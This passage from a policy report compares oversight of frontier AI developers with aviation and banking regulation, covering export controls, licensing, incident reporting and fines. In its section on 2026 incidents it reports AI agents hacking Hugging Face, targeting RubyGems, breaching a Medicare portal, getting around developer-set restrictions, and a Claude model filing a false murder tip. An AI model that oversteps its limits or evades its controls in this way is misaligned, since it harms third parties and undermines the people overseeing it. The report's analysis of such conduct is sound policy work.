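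*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers might fit that definition. The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes finished programs. The department's power is therefore clearest over the weights, which ordinary users never receive, and much less certain over the remote access that the letter stopped.

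A court might have settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it also planned to seek an injunction. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### How the models came back

Access returned in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. An annex named roughly 100 American institutions as the partners. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but it did not mention Fable.

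By then Anthropic had been working with the government for two weeks on a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the filter stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming work. On June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was back on sale worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. Mythos remained limited to approved organisations.

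*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions of the settlement, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its word. Unlike any of the industry's joint commitments, these promises carry a penalty. But they bind only one company, and the department that negotiated them decides whether to impose the penalty.

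On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House objected to how the department had acted and sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what would get the models restored.

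Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none for this kind of letter, S&P Global (2026) reported. An ordinary licence application, by contrast, also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the risk assessment came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing group elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

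### Licensing without a licence

Under de facto licensing, no law requires permission to release a model, but companies act as if they needed it. On the day Trump signed the executive order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised its voluntary design in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), but warned that it could become a de facto gatekeeping regime. A later article in Just Security noted that the order rejects licensing but creates much of what a licensing system would need, above all a government test of when a model has become dangerous.

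OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence that the prediction came true. On June 26, with Fable still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman said the company had planned an open launch but restricted it at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

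Both left and right have made this charge. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the framework is voluntary "in name only", and in June Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) was already calling the result an involuntary preapproval regime. In December, VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) described the agency's efforts as in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime".

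Two companies in one summer are a small sample, and both had their own motives for cooperating with a government that is also a customer. Anthropic had been giving American officials early access to its models for nearly two years before the shutdown. A developer could still decline to take part in the framework without an automatic penalty. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a general licensing system.

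Still, the term fits what OpenAI did. The company had a finished model and a launch plan, and it waited for approval even though no statute prevented the launch. But the term overstates what a developer gets, because a licence also protects its holder. An airline with valid certificates knows that it may fly until the FAA can justify stopping it, while a developer that has been through the NSA's review has no such assurance.

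The episode changes the compliance calculation from the first section. The loss from exclusion, X, used to be close to zero for an American developer and can now be the entire world market for its newest model. That is a powerful deterrent against displeasing officials, which is different from a deterrent against breaking a rule. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and after the June letter Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated having thrown the company out. Nobody has shown that the quarrel caused the export order, but without published criteria Anthropic couldn't show that it did. Other companies could reasonably conclude that good relations with the administration mattered as much as good safeguards.

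### What an aviation grounding has that the June order lacked

The speed of Commerce's action was not the defect. The FAA also grounds aircraft without warning, and a government that has to wait for a hearing while a dangerous model is in use will often act too late. Commerce acted three days after the launch, before anyone had reported an attack, whereas the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying for more than four months after the first crash.

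The two cases differ in whether standards were published in advance, whether the government explained its decision publicly, and whether the company could appeal quickly. An aircraft maker can read the airworthiness standards years in advance, but Anthropic had no published standard for how resistant to jailbreaks a model must be. Anthropic says that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant, so a rule that allowed a recall for any jailbreak would stop all new releases. The FAA published its reasons for grounding the 737 MAX and later the conditions for its return. Commerce sent a private letter, which became public only because Bloomberg obtained it, and also negotiated the conditions in private. Anthropic could not take the dispute about the evidence to a specialist tribunal with a deadline of days, like the transportation board.

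Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, if a statute creates it and the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Maldonado suggests borrowing from software security, where whoever finds a flaw tells the company confidentially and gives it a fixed period to make repairs. The government would escalate only if the repair failed, and would do so in stages, perhaps restricting the most capable version before shutting everything down. De Mooy wants a time limit on reviews, after which the developer may release the model unless the government cites a legal power to stop it and gives written reasons. She also wants an appeal to a different authority.

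These protections have drawbacks. A deadline helps a developer that can drag out a technical argument, and regulators may need longer than 30 days to understand a new model. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX for twenty months because airlines had other aircraft. Customers have other AI models too, but a developer that lost twenty months at the current pace of development would probably be unable to catch up, so it would fight a suspension much harder than Boeing fought the grounding.

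### Recall in Europe and filing in China

The EU's AI Act has no certificate for general-purpose models either. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, but it can release the model without waiting for an answer. The Act presumes that a model meets the threshold if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

After a model is released, Article 93 allows the Commission to ask its provider to meet its legal duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawing a product means no longer supplying it, and recalling it means getting back what customers already have. For a model that runs on the provider's own servers, both amount to cutting off European users. The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one faces a fine.

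The procedure is closer to aviation's than to that of the American letter in June. The Commission can first open a structured dialogue, in which the provider may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. It must give its reasons and, except in urgent cases, allow the provider at least ten working days to respond. The provider can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts. But the Commission has had these powers for only four months, and they reach only the European market. The American letter had much weaker legal foundations, yet it made two models unavailable worldwide in one evening.

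China comes closest to requiring permission before release. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures of 2023, a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This covers almost every public chatbot. Under the older rules that the article cites, providers have ten working days after launch to complete the filing. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, treats the filing as an approval. Baidu and several other companies did not open their chatbots to the general public until they had clearance, at the end of August 2023. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

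So China also has de facto licensing, but with published tests. A technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. One test requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. The system mainly controls what chatbots say, so a model with dangerous hacking skills could pass. It also does not cover developers that offer no service to the public in mainland China.

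All these powers of withdrawal work best on models that stay on the developer's servers. When a company publishes an open-weight model, anyone can copy it, and a withdrawal order can close the company's download page but cannot delete the copies. Maldonado concludes that any evaluation of such models must happen before publication. An aviation authority can ground an unsafe aircraft years after the first delivery, but a regulator would have to block an unsafe open-weight model before its release.

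## How breaches come to light

If nobody outside a company finds out about a breach, the chance of punishment, p in the compliance calculation, is zero. Aviation and banking authorities have several ways to learn about problems that companies don't volunteer. In AI, outsiders learned of several incidents in 2026 only when the developer disclosed them, sometimes months later.

### Inspection and audit in aviation

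American airlines must let FAA inspectors examine their aircraft, records and premises at any time. An inspector who shows the captain the right credentials can ride in the cockpit. Refusing an inspection is itself a breach, and an airline can lose its certificate for it. Countries also inspect foreign airliners when they land or depart, as the Chicago Convention allows.

ICAO, in turn, audits the national authorities through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, which has been compulsory for member states since 1999. The auditors assess whether a country can supervise its own aviation industry, and do not inspect airlines themselves. They work through several hundred set questions, such as whether the country has an adequate aviation law and enough qualified inspectors. The country's score is the share of satisfactory answers, and the world average is around 70 percent. ICAO publishes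 the scores, and other governments can act on them. No international body audits national AI regulators in this way.

### Accidents and near misses

An authority that certified an aircraft may be reluctant to find that it made a mistake, so ICAO's rules require accident investigators to be independent of that authority. In the United States, the investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board, which has been separate from the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, since 1975. Airlines must notify the board immediately of any accident and of certain incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. They must also preserve the wreckage and recordings.

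The National Transportation Safety Board invites the manufacturer and the airline to take part in an investigation because it needs their engineers, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and controls what participants may publish. After the 737 MAX 9 blowout, Boeing discussed unreleased findings with reporters, and the board cut off the company's access to investigation information. The board cannot order changes to an aircraft. It makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must respond to them within 90 days.

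Under ICAO's rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's final report out of lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can use the facts its investigators gathered. Victims can still sue and the FAA can still punish the airline, but they have to prove their own case. This gives people who know what went wrong somewhat less reason to keep quiet.

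Pilots can also report their own mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year and soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

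NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports. NASA removes the names from reports before sharing what it has learned. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days avoids a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

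### Examiners inside banks

American bank examiners have a legal right to see all of a bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. Most banks get a full on-site examination every 12 to 18 months, but at the largest banks a team of examiners works on the premises all year. A bank can't choose its examiners, send them away or edit their findings. Senior examiners who leave generally have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

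Even examiners with good access may find problems that nobody acts on. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had noticed many of the problems, but their superiors had not forced the bank to fix them. The public could not have known this because examination reports are secret.

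### What American states require developers to report

Legal duties to report AI incidents are recent. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since passed their own reporting laws.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours from January 2027. California, New York and Illinois can all fine a developer that fails to report. California also makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. From 2028, Illinois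 will require a yearly independent audit.

These deadlines are fairly short, but they apply to very few events. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same four ways. Three of the four require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If aviation used a definition like this, an airline whose crew put out a fire in flight and landed safely would usually not have to report it.

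California also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to deal with these risks. NASA's system accepts reports from anyone involved in flying, including mechanics and cabin crew.

### The incidents of 2026

Four incidents show how long outsiders had to wait to learn what had happened. All four involved agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with little human direction.

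| Where it happened | Developer | Date | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, a software registry | OpenAI | May | September |
| Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI | June | September |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | July | July 16 (the breach) and July 21 (whose models) |
| Philadelphia police website | Anthropic | July | About two months later (the police) and October 9 (the public) |

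In the Medicare case, the government did not hear about the breach of its own system for about three months. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In Philadelphia, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the submission "unacceptable", The Business Times reported in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

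The Hugging Face intrusion came to light much faster because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, before it knew which model was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

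Independent security researchers exposed the RubyGems case. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, they said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious allegations.

The commentary *The Courtesy Regime* claims that everything we know about failures to contain AI, "we know because someone volunteered it". This slightly exaggerates, because a victim discovered one of the four known cases and a group of outside researchers discovered another. But no public authority was the first to discover any of them. There may well be other cases that no one has disclosed, and we can't estimate how many from the public ones.

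The state laws would probably have made little difference. Nobody was injured in the Medicare or Philadelphia cases, so neither clearly meets the definition. Even if they did, California counts its 15 days from the developer's discovery, so a company with poor monitoring can take months to notice an incident and still report it on time. The report also goes to an office in California, so filing it would not by itself have informed the Australian government or the Philadelphia police.

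The Hugging Face breach was much more serious, but Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it under these laws. It injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the category for deception could apply. The models got around restrictions that OpenAI had set, but it is unclear whether they tried to hide this. The behavior must also fall outside what the test was designed to elicit, and this condition was arguably met because the test was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk, because a single intrusion with limited damage falls far short of mass casualties.

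The larger problem is that the definition makes the duty to report depend on whether a model was deceptive or the risk has grown, which officials often can't tell until they have investigated. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report whenever an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or shows that a safety measure failed. They would extend the duty to models that a company uses only internally, since these are often its most capable and may have fewer safeguards. They also want to give authorities the power to investigate, because the present laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

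### The EU's first information requests

The EU's AI Act imposes a broader duty, requiring providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the office, which suggests that the duty had some effect. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

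A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems case or on another in which its agents had used a German-language website as a message board. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it, and OpenAI seems to have read the reporting duty narrowly.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers models still in testing. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and lawyers disagree about what happens when a model leaves a test environment meant to contain it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

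The AI Office can formally request information from companies, while the state offices have to rely on what companies choose to report. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler says the office had been very cooperative until then. Only some providers received requests, and those whose models carry systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

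Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the contents of the requests to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The office asked how developers protect their models against theft by people or by an AI, including how they secure their buildings. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the office can send another and then impose a fine.

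Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August. In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's incidents after the office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Under the American arrangements, by contrast, a company can largely decide for itself when it has explained enough. The office still depends on honest answers, but it can test a model itself if it doubts them. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so it may hear about a problem from someone other than the developer.

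### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest thing in AI to a resident bank examiner is a contractual arrangement. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given a six-person team from METR access similar to an employee's, including company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

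A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of resident examiners at large banks. The daily access may be similar, but the legal position is very different because each AI company chooses its own evaluators and negotiates what they can see. But the public learns more from METR than from a bank examiner, whose report stays secret.

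How much the public learns from an outside assessment depends on what the company redacts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they have to trust METR's judgment of that evidence, which makes its independence more important.

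The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach was more limited. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. Redwood Research says the investigators made corrections after feedback from OpenAI and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

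They still produced 91 pages on a breach that the law arguably did not require OpenAI to report to any American state. But the transportation board decides for itself which events to investigate and for how long. In the 737 MAX 9 case the board restricted the manufacturer's access to information, whereas OpenAI set the limits on the people investigating it.

METR has proposed a system closer to the aviation model, in which companies would log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that these researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Voluntary cooperation has already allowed METR to document 44 incidents at major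 developers in its May 2026 report. But the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Critics doubt that any such arrangement can restrain a company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has there. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it was auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight.

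METR has no authority over the companies it evaluates, and more staff would not change that. It can still embarrass them, and a company that ended METR's access after a critical report would have to explain why. This is a real deterrent, though perhaps a weak one for a company that believes it is about to fall behind its competitors.

Giving outsiders access also creates risks. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in 2026, although the key only worked for public models and METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. A government inspectorate with the same access would be an equally attractive target.

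### Separating reporting from liability

A company that reports an incident gives evidence to regulators, competitors and anyone who might sue it. Aviation reduces this problem by protecting people who report, and several proposals would do something similar for AI. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could submit anonymous, combined reports, so that governments learn about problems without punishing whoever uncovered them. They also want firm confidentiality rules and a minimum standard for risk assessments. Without that standard, a company that must report whatever its assessments find has a reason to assess less.

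The EU has taken a small step in this direction. Under the Commission's template for reporting serious incidents, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This falls well short of immunity, because the AI Office could still investigate because of the report.

NASA's system is an imperfect model because it mostly protects individuals. A pilot who reports a mistake reveals little that an airline's competitors could use, and the airline remains responsible for its aircraft. In AI, the company that reports is usually the one whose product went wrong, so protecting the report could end up protecting the company. A closer precedent is the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which lets an airline avoid a fine for an unintentional violation if it reports the violation before the FAA finds out, stops it immediately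 and agrees on a lasting fix.

A rule like this would suit cases like the Philadelphia tip, where the harm was small and silence mainly kept others from learning from what happened. It would suit the Hugging Face breach less well, since an outside company suffered the damage and would reasonably expect compensation. Aviation handles such cases by protecting the investigators' conclusions but leaving victims free to sue. Anonymity would also be hard to preserve with so few frontier developers, because readers could often guess which company had filed a report.

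### The lack of an agreed measure of safety

A more basic objection is that an inspector needs a standard to inspect against. Aviation's standard for flight software requires developers to trace every requirement to the code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. At the strictest level, code that serves no stated requirement counts as a fault even if it works. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains why this method does not work for AI. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so no line of code corresponds to a particular requirement. The same input can also produce different outputs. Aviation regulators have acknowledged the problem and are working on new standards.

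The usual substitute is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that produces a score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that once companies optimise for a benchmark, the score can rise without the model improving in the way the benchmark was supposed to measure. Evaluators may also have a conflict of interest if the companies they assess pay them. Even very good access doesn't remove uncertainty. METR says that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

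This objection is strong against any scheme that would certify a model as safe, but much weaker against incident reporting. Nobody needs a general measure of safety to establish that an agent entered a government portal in June and that the government heard about it in September. Bank examiners also work without a single measure. They use ratios where they can, but also grade the quality of a bank's management, which is largely a matter of judgment.

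An inspector could similarly check whether a developer ran the tests in its safety framework, whether its monitoring worked, and whether its staff reported problems promptly. The auditors who start work in Illinois in 2028 should be able to do this. They will find it harder to judge whether the framework itself was good enough, because each developer writes its own.

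## What a breach costs

Aviation and banking authorities have a wide range of penalties, so they can penalize a small breach lightly and still threaten harsher penalties against a company that ignores them. The laws on frontier models rely mostly on fines.

### From warning letter to prosecution

An FAA inspector who finds a minor, unintentional breach may settle it with retraining or a warning notice. For a more serious breach, the agency can fine the company, limit what it does, or suspend its certificates. It refers suspected crimes to the Justice Department.

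Bank supervisors usually begin with a confidential finding that the bank must fix, like the 31 that were open at Silicon Valley Bank. If the bank does nothing, they can issue a public order and impose daily fines of up to about $2.5 million for the worst violations. They can stop it from paying dividends, opening branches or growing. They can also ban individuals from banking. In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency banned John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, for life, and he agreed to pay $17.5 million. A bank can ultimately lose its licence, and prosecutors can charge both the bank and its staff.

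### Why a limit on growth can hurt more than a fine

Fines in these industries are often small. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA eventually proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, the most the law allowed, for hundreds of quality failures and other breaches. Boeing's revenue in 2024 was $66.5 billion, or about $3.1 million every 25 minutes.

Within weeks of the accident, the FAA had also limited Boeing to building 38 of its 737 MAX aircraft a month until quality control improved. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. If an aircraft sells for about $50 million, the four extra aircraft are worth $200 million a month, more than sixty times the proposed fine. But the limit had little effect until the middle of 2025, because production problems and a strike kept Boeing below 38 a month. Boeing also had thousands of unfilled orders, so the limit delayed most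 of these sales rather than preventing them.

Wells Fargo is a clearer case. Its staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and in 2016 the authorities fined it $185 million, about three days' profit. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve capped the bank's assets at their end-2017 level, about $1.95 trillion, until it improved its governance and risk controls. The cap lasted until June 2025. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, JPMorgan Chase's assets grew from $2.5 trillion to $4.0 trillion, while Wells Fargo's hardly changed. The cap doesn't explain the whole difference, since JPMorgan also bought a failed bank. When the Federal Reserve lifted the cap, Wells Fargo celebrated by giving each full-time employee $2,000. It had more than 200,000 staff, so this cost about twice as much as the 2016 fine.

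TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian group, received both kinds of penalty at once. It had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over six years, and criminals had laundered hundreds of millions of dollars through its accounts. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, and the group agreed to pay about $3.1 billion, roughly 7 percent of its revenue that year. The comptroller's office also capped the assets of TD's American banks at $434 billion, and it can make the banks reduce their assets by up to 7 percent if they miss the deadlines for fixing their controls.

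A company pays a fine once, and its investors can often estimate the amount in advance. A limit on growth costs the company more each month until the regulator is satisfied, so managers have a continuing reason to fix the problem. It costs the most when the company has the best opportunities to expand. But it also harms customers. Airlines waited longer for aircraft, and in 2020 the Federal Reserve had to relax the Wells Fargo cap so that the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses.

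A similar limit would severely penalize a frontier developer, because its investors are paying largely for future growth. A regulator could cap the computing power the developer uses for training or the number of customers it serves. None of the main AI laws in the EU and the American states provides for such a cap, or for banning a person from running an AI company. A seven-year cap like the one on Wells Fargo would probably destroy the company, so regulators might hesitate to use it.

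### Maximum fines in AI law

The EU has by far the largest fines. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The breach must be intentional or negligent. The Commission can also fine a provider that gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a request to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It doesn't have to go to court first, but it must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. If the provider appeals, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

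In California, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427*. Illinois has the same maximums as New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

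In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and a court decides the amount. California and New York penalize developers for the same four things: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow their own safety framework. A developer that follows a weak framework therefore commits no violation of this kind, even if it releases a dangerous model.

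Legislators had considered much higher fines. Late changes to California's SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying. An earlier version of New York's law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor pressed for lower amounts, according to the New York Law Journal (2025), which calls the resulting stakes "modest".

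Even small fines can discourage early reporting. The law firm BurgherGray notes in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) that the New York law does not appear to protect a developer that reports early in good faith and later has to correct the report. A company might therefore wait until it is certain, which defeats the purpose of a 72-hour deadline.

As of early December 2026, no authority had announced a fine on a frontier developer under any of these laws. New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August, and in November civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Regulators have used older laws. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over ChatGPT's use of personal data, and OpenAI appealed.

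Penalties are rare across AI governance. Covi Franklin's *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (2026) scored 21 laws, declarations and company frameworks on how they handle 29 risks. A document scored 0 for ignoring a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The average was 0.64. When Franklin grouped the risks into eight areas, only 2 percent of the scores were 3s, almost all of them for two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. Anthropic's voluntary framework scored 2.3 on keeping AI under human control, against 1.3 for the AI Act, but no company framework scored a 3 on any risk.

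The scores are one person's judgement from April 2026, before the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models and before Illinois passed its law. The average also exaggerates the problem because it counts zeros for risks that a document was never meant to cover. A company's framework on biological weapons, for example, loses points for not covering unemployment. The lack of enforcement is a more reliable finding, since it is fairly easy to check whether a document provides for penalties. But a law can score a 3 even if its fine is too small to matter to a large company.

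### Fines compared with revenue

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, so its maximum EU fine in 2026 would be 3 percent of that, or about $390 million. Suppose OpenAI could gain $200 million by skipping required tests, the same amount as the developer in the earlier hypothetical case. That is about 6 percent of its average quarterly revenue in 2025, so the assumption is not extravagant. The last column of the table divides this gain by the fine, assuming the company faces no other penalty.

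| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $13 billion revenue | Chance of punishment needed to offset a $200 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $390 million | 3% | 51% |
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.008% | Impossible |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.008% | Impossible |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 0.023% | Impossible |

The state fines would not offset the gain even if the authorities caught and punished every breach. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue, $1 million is about 40 minutes of sales. An attorney general could allege several violations at once, but matching the gain would take 200 violations at $1 million each. The state fines also matter less as a developer grows, because they don't rise with revenue as the EU's maximum does. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum EU fine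 would be about $12 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's revenue.

Even the EU's deterrent is weaker than the table suggests, because regulators seldom impose the maximum. The EU's data-protection law allows fines of up to 4 percent of turnover, but the €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023, a record at the time, was about 1 percent. A fine of 1 percent of turnover would cost OpenAI $130 million, less than the assumed gain even if punishment were certain. The Commission must also consider a provider's commitments under the EU's code of practice when it sets a fine, so signatories may pay less.

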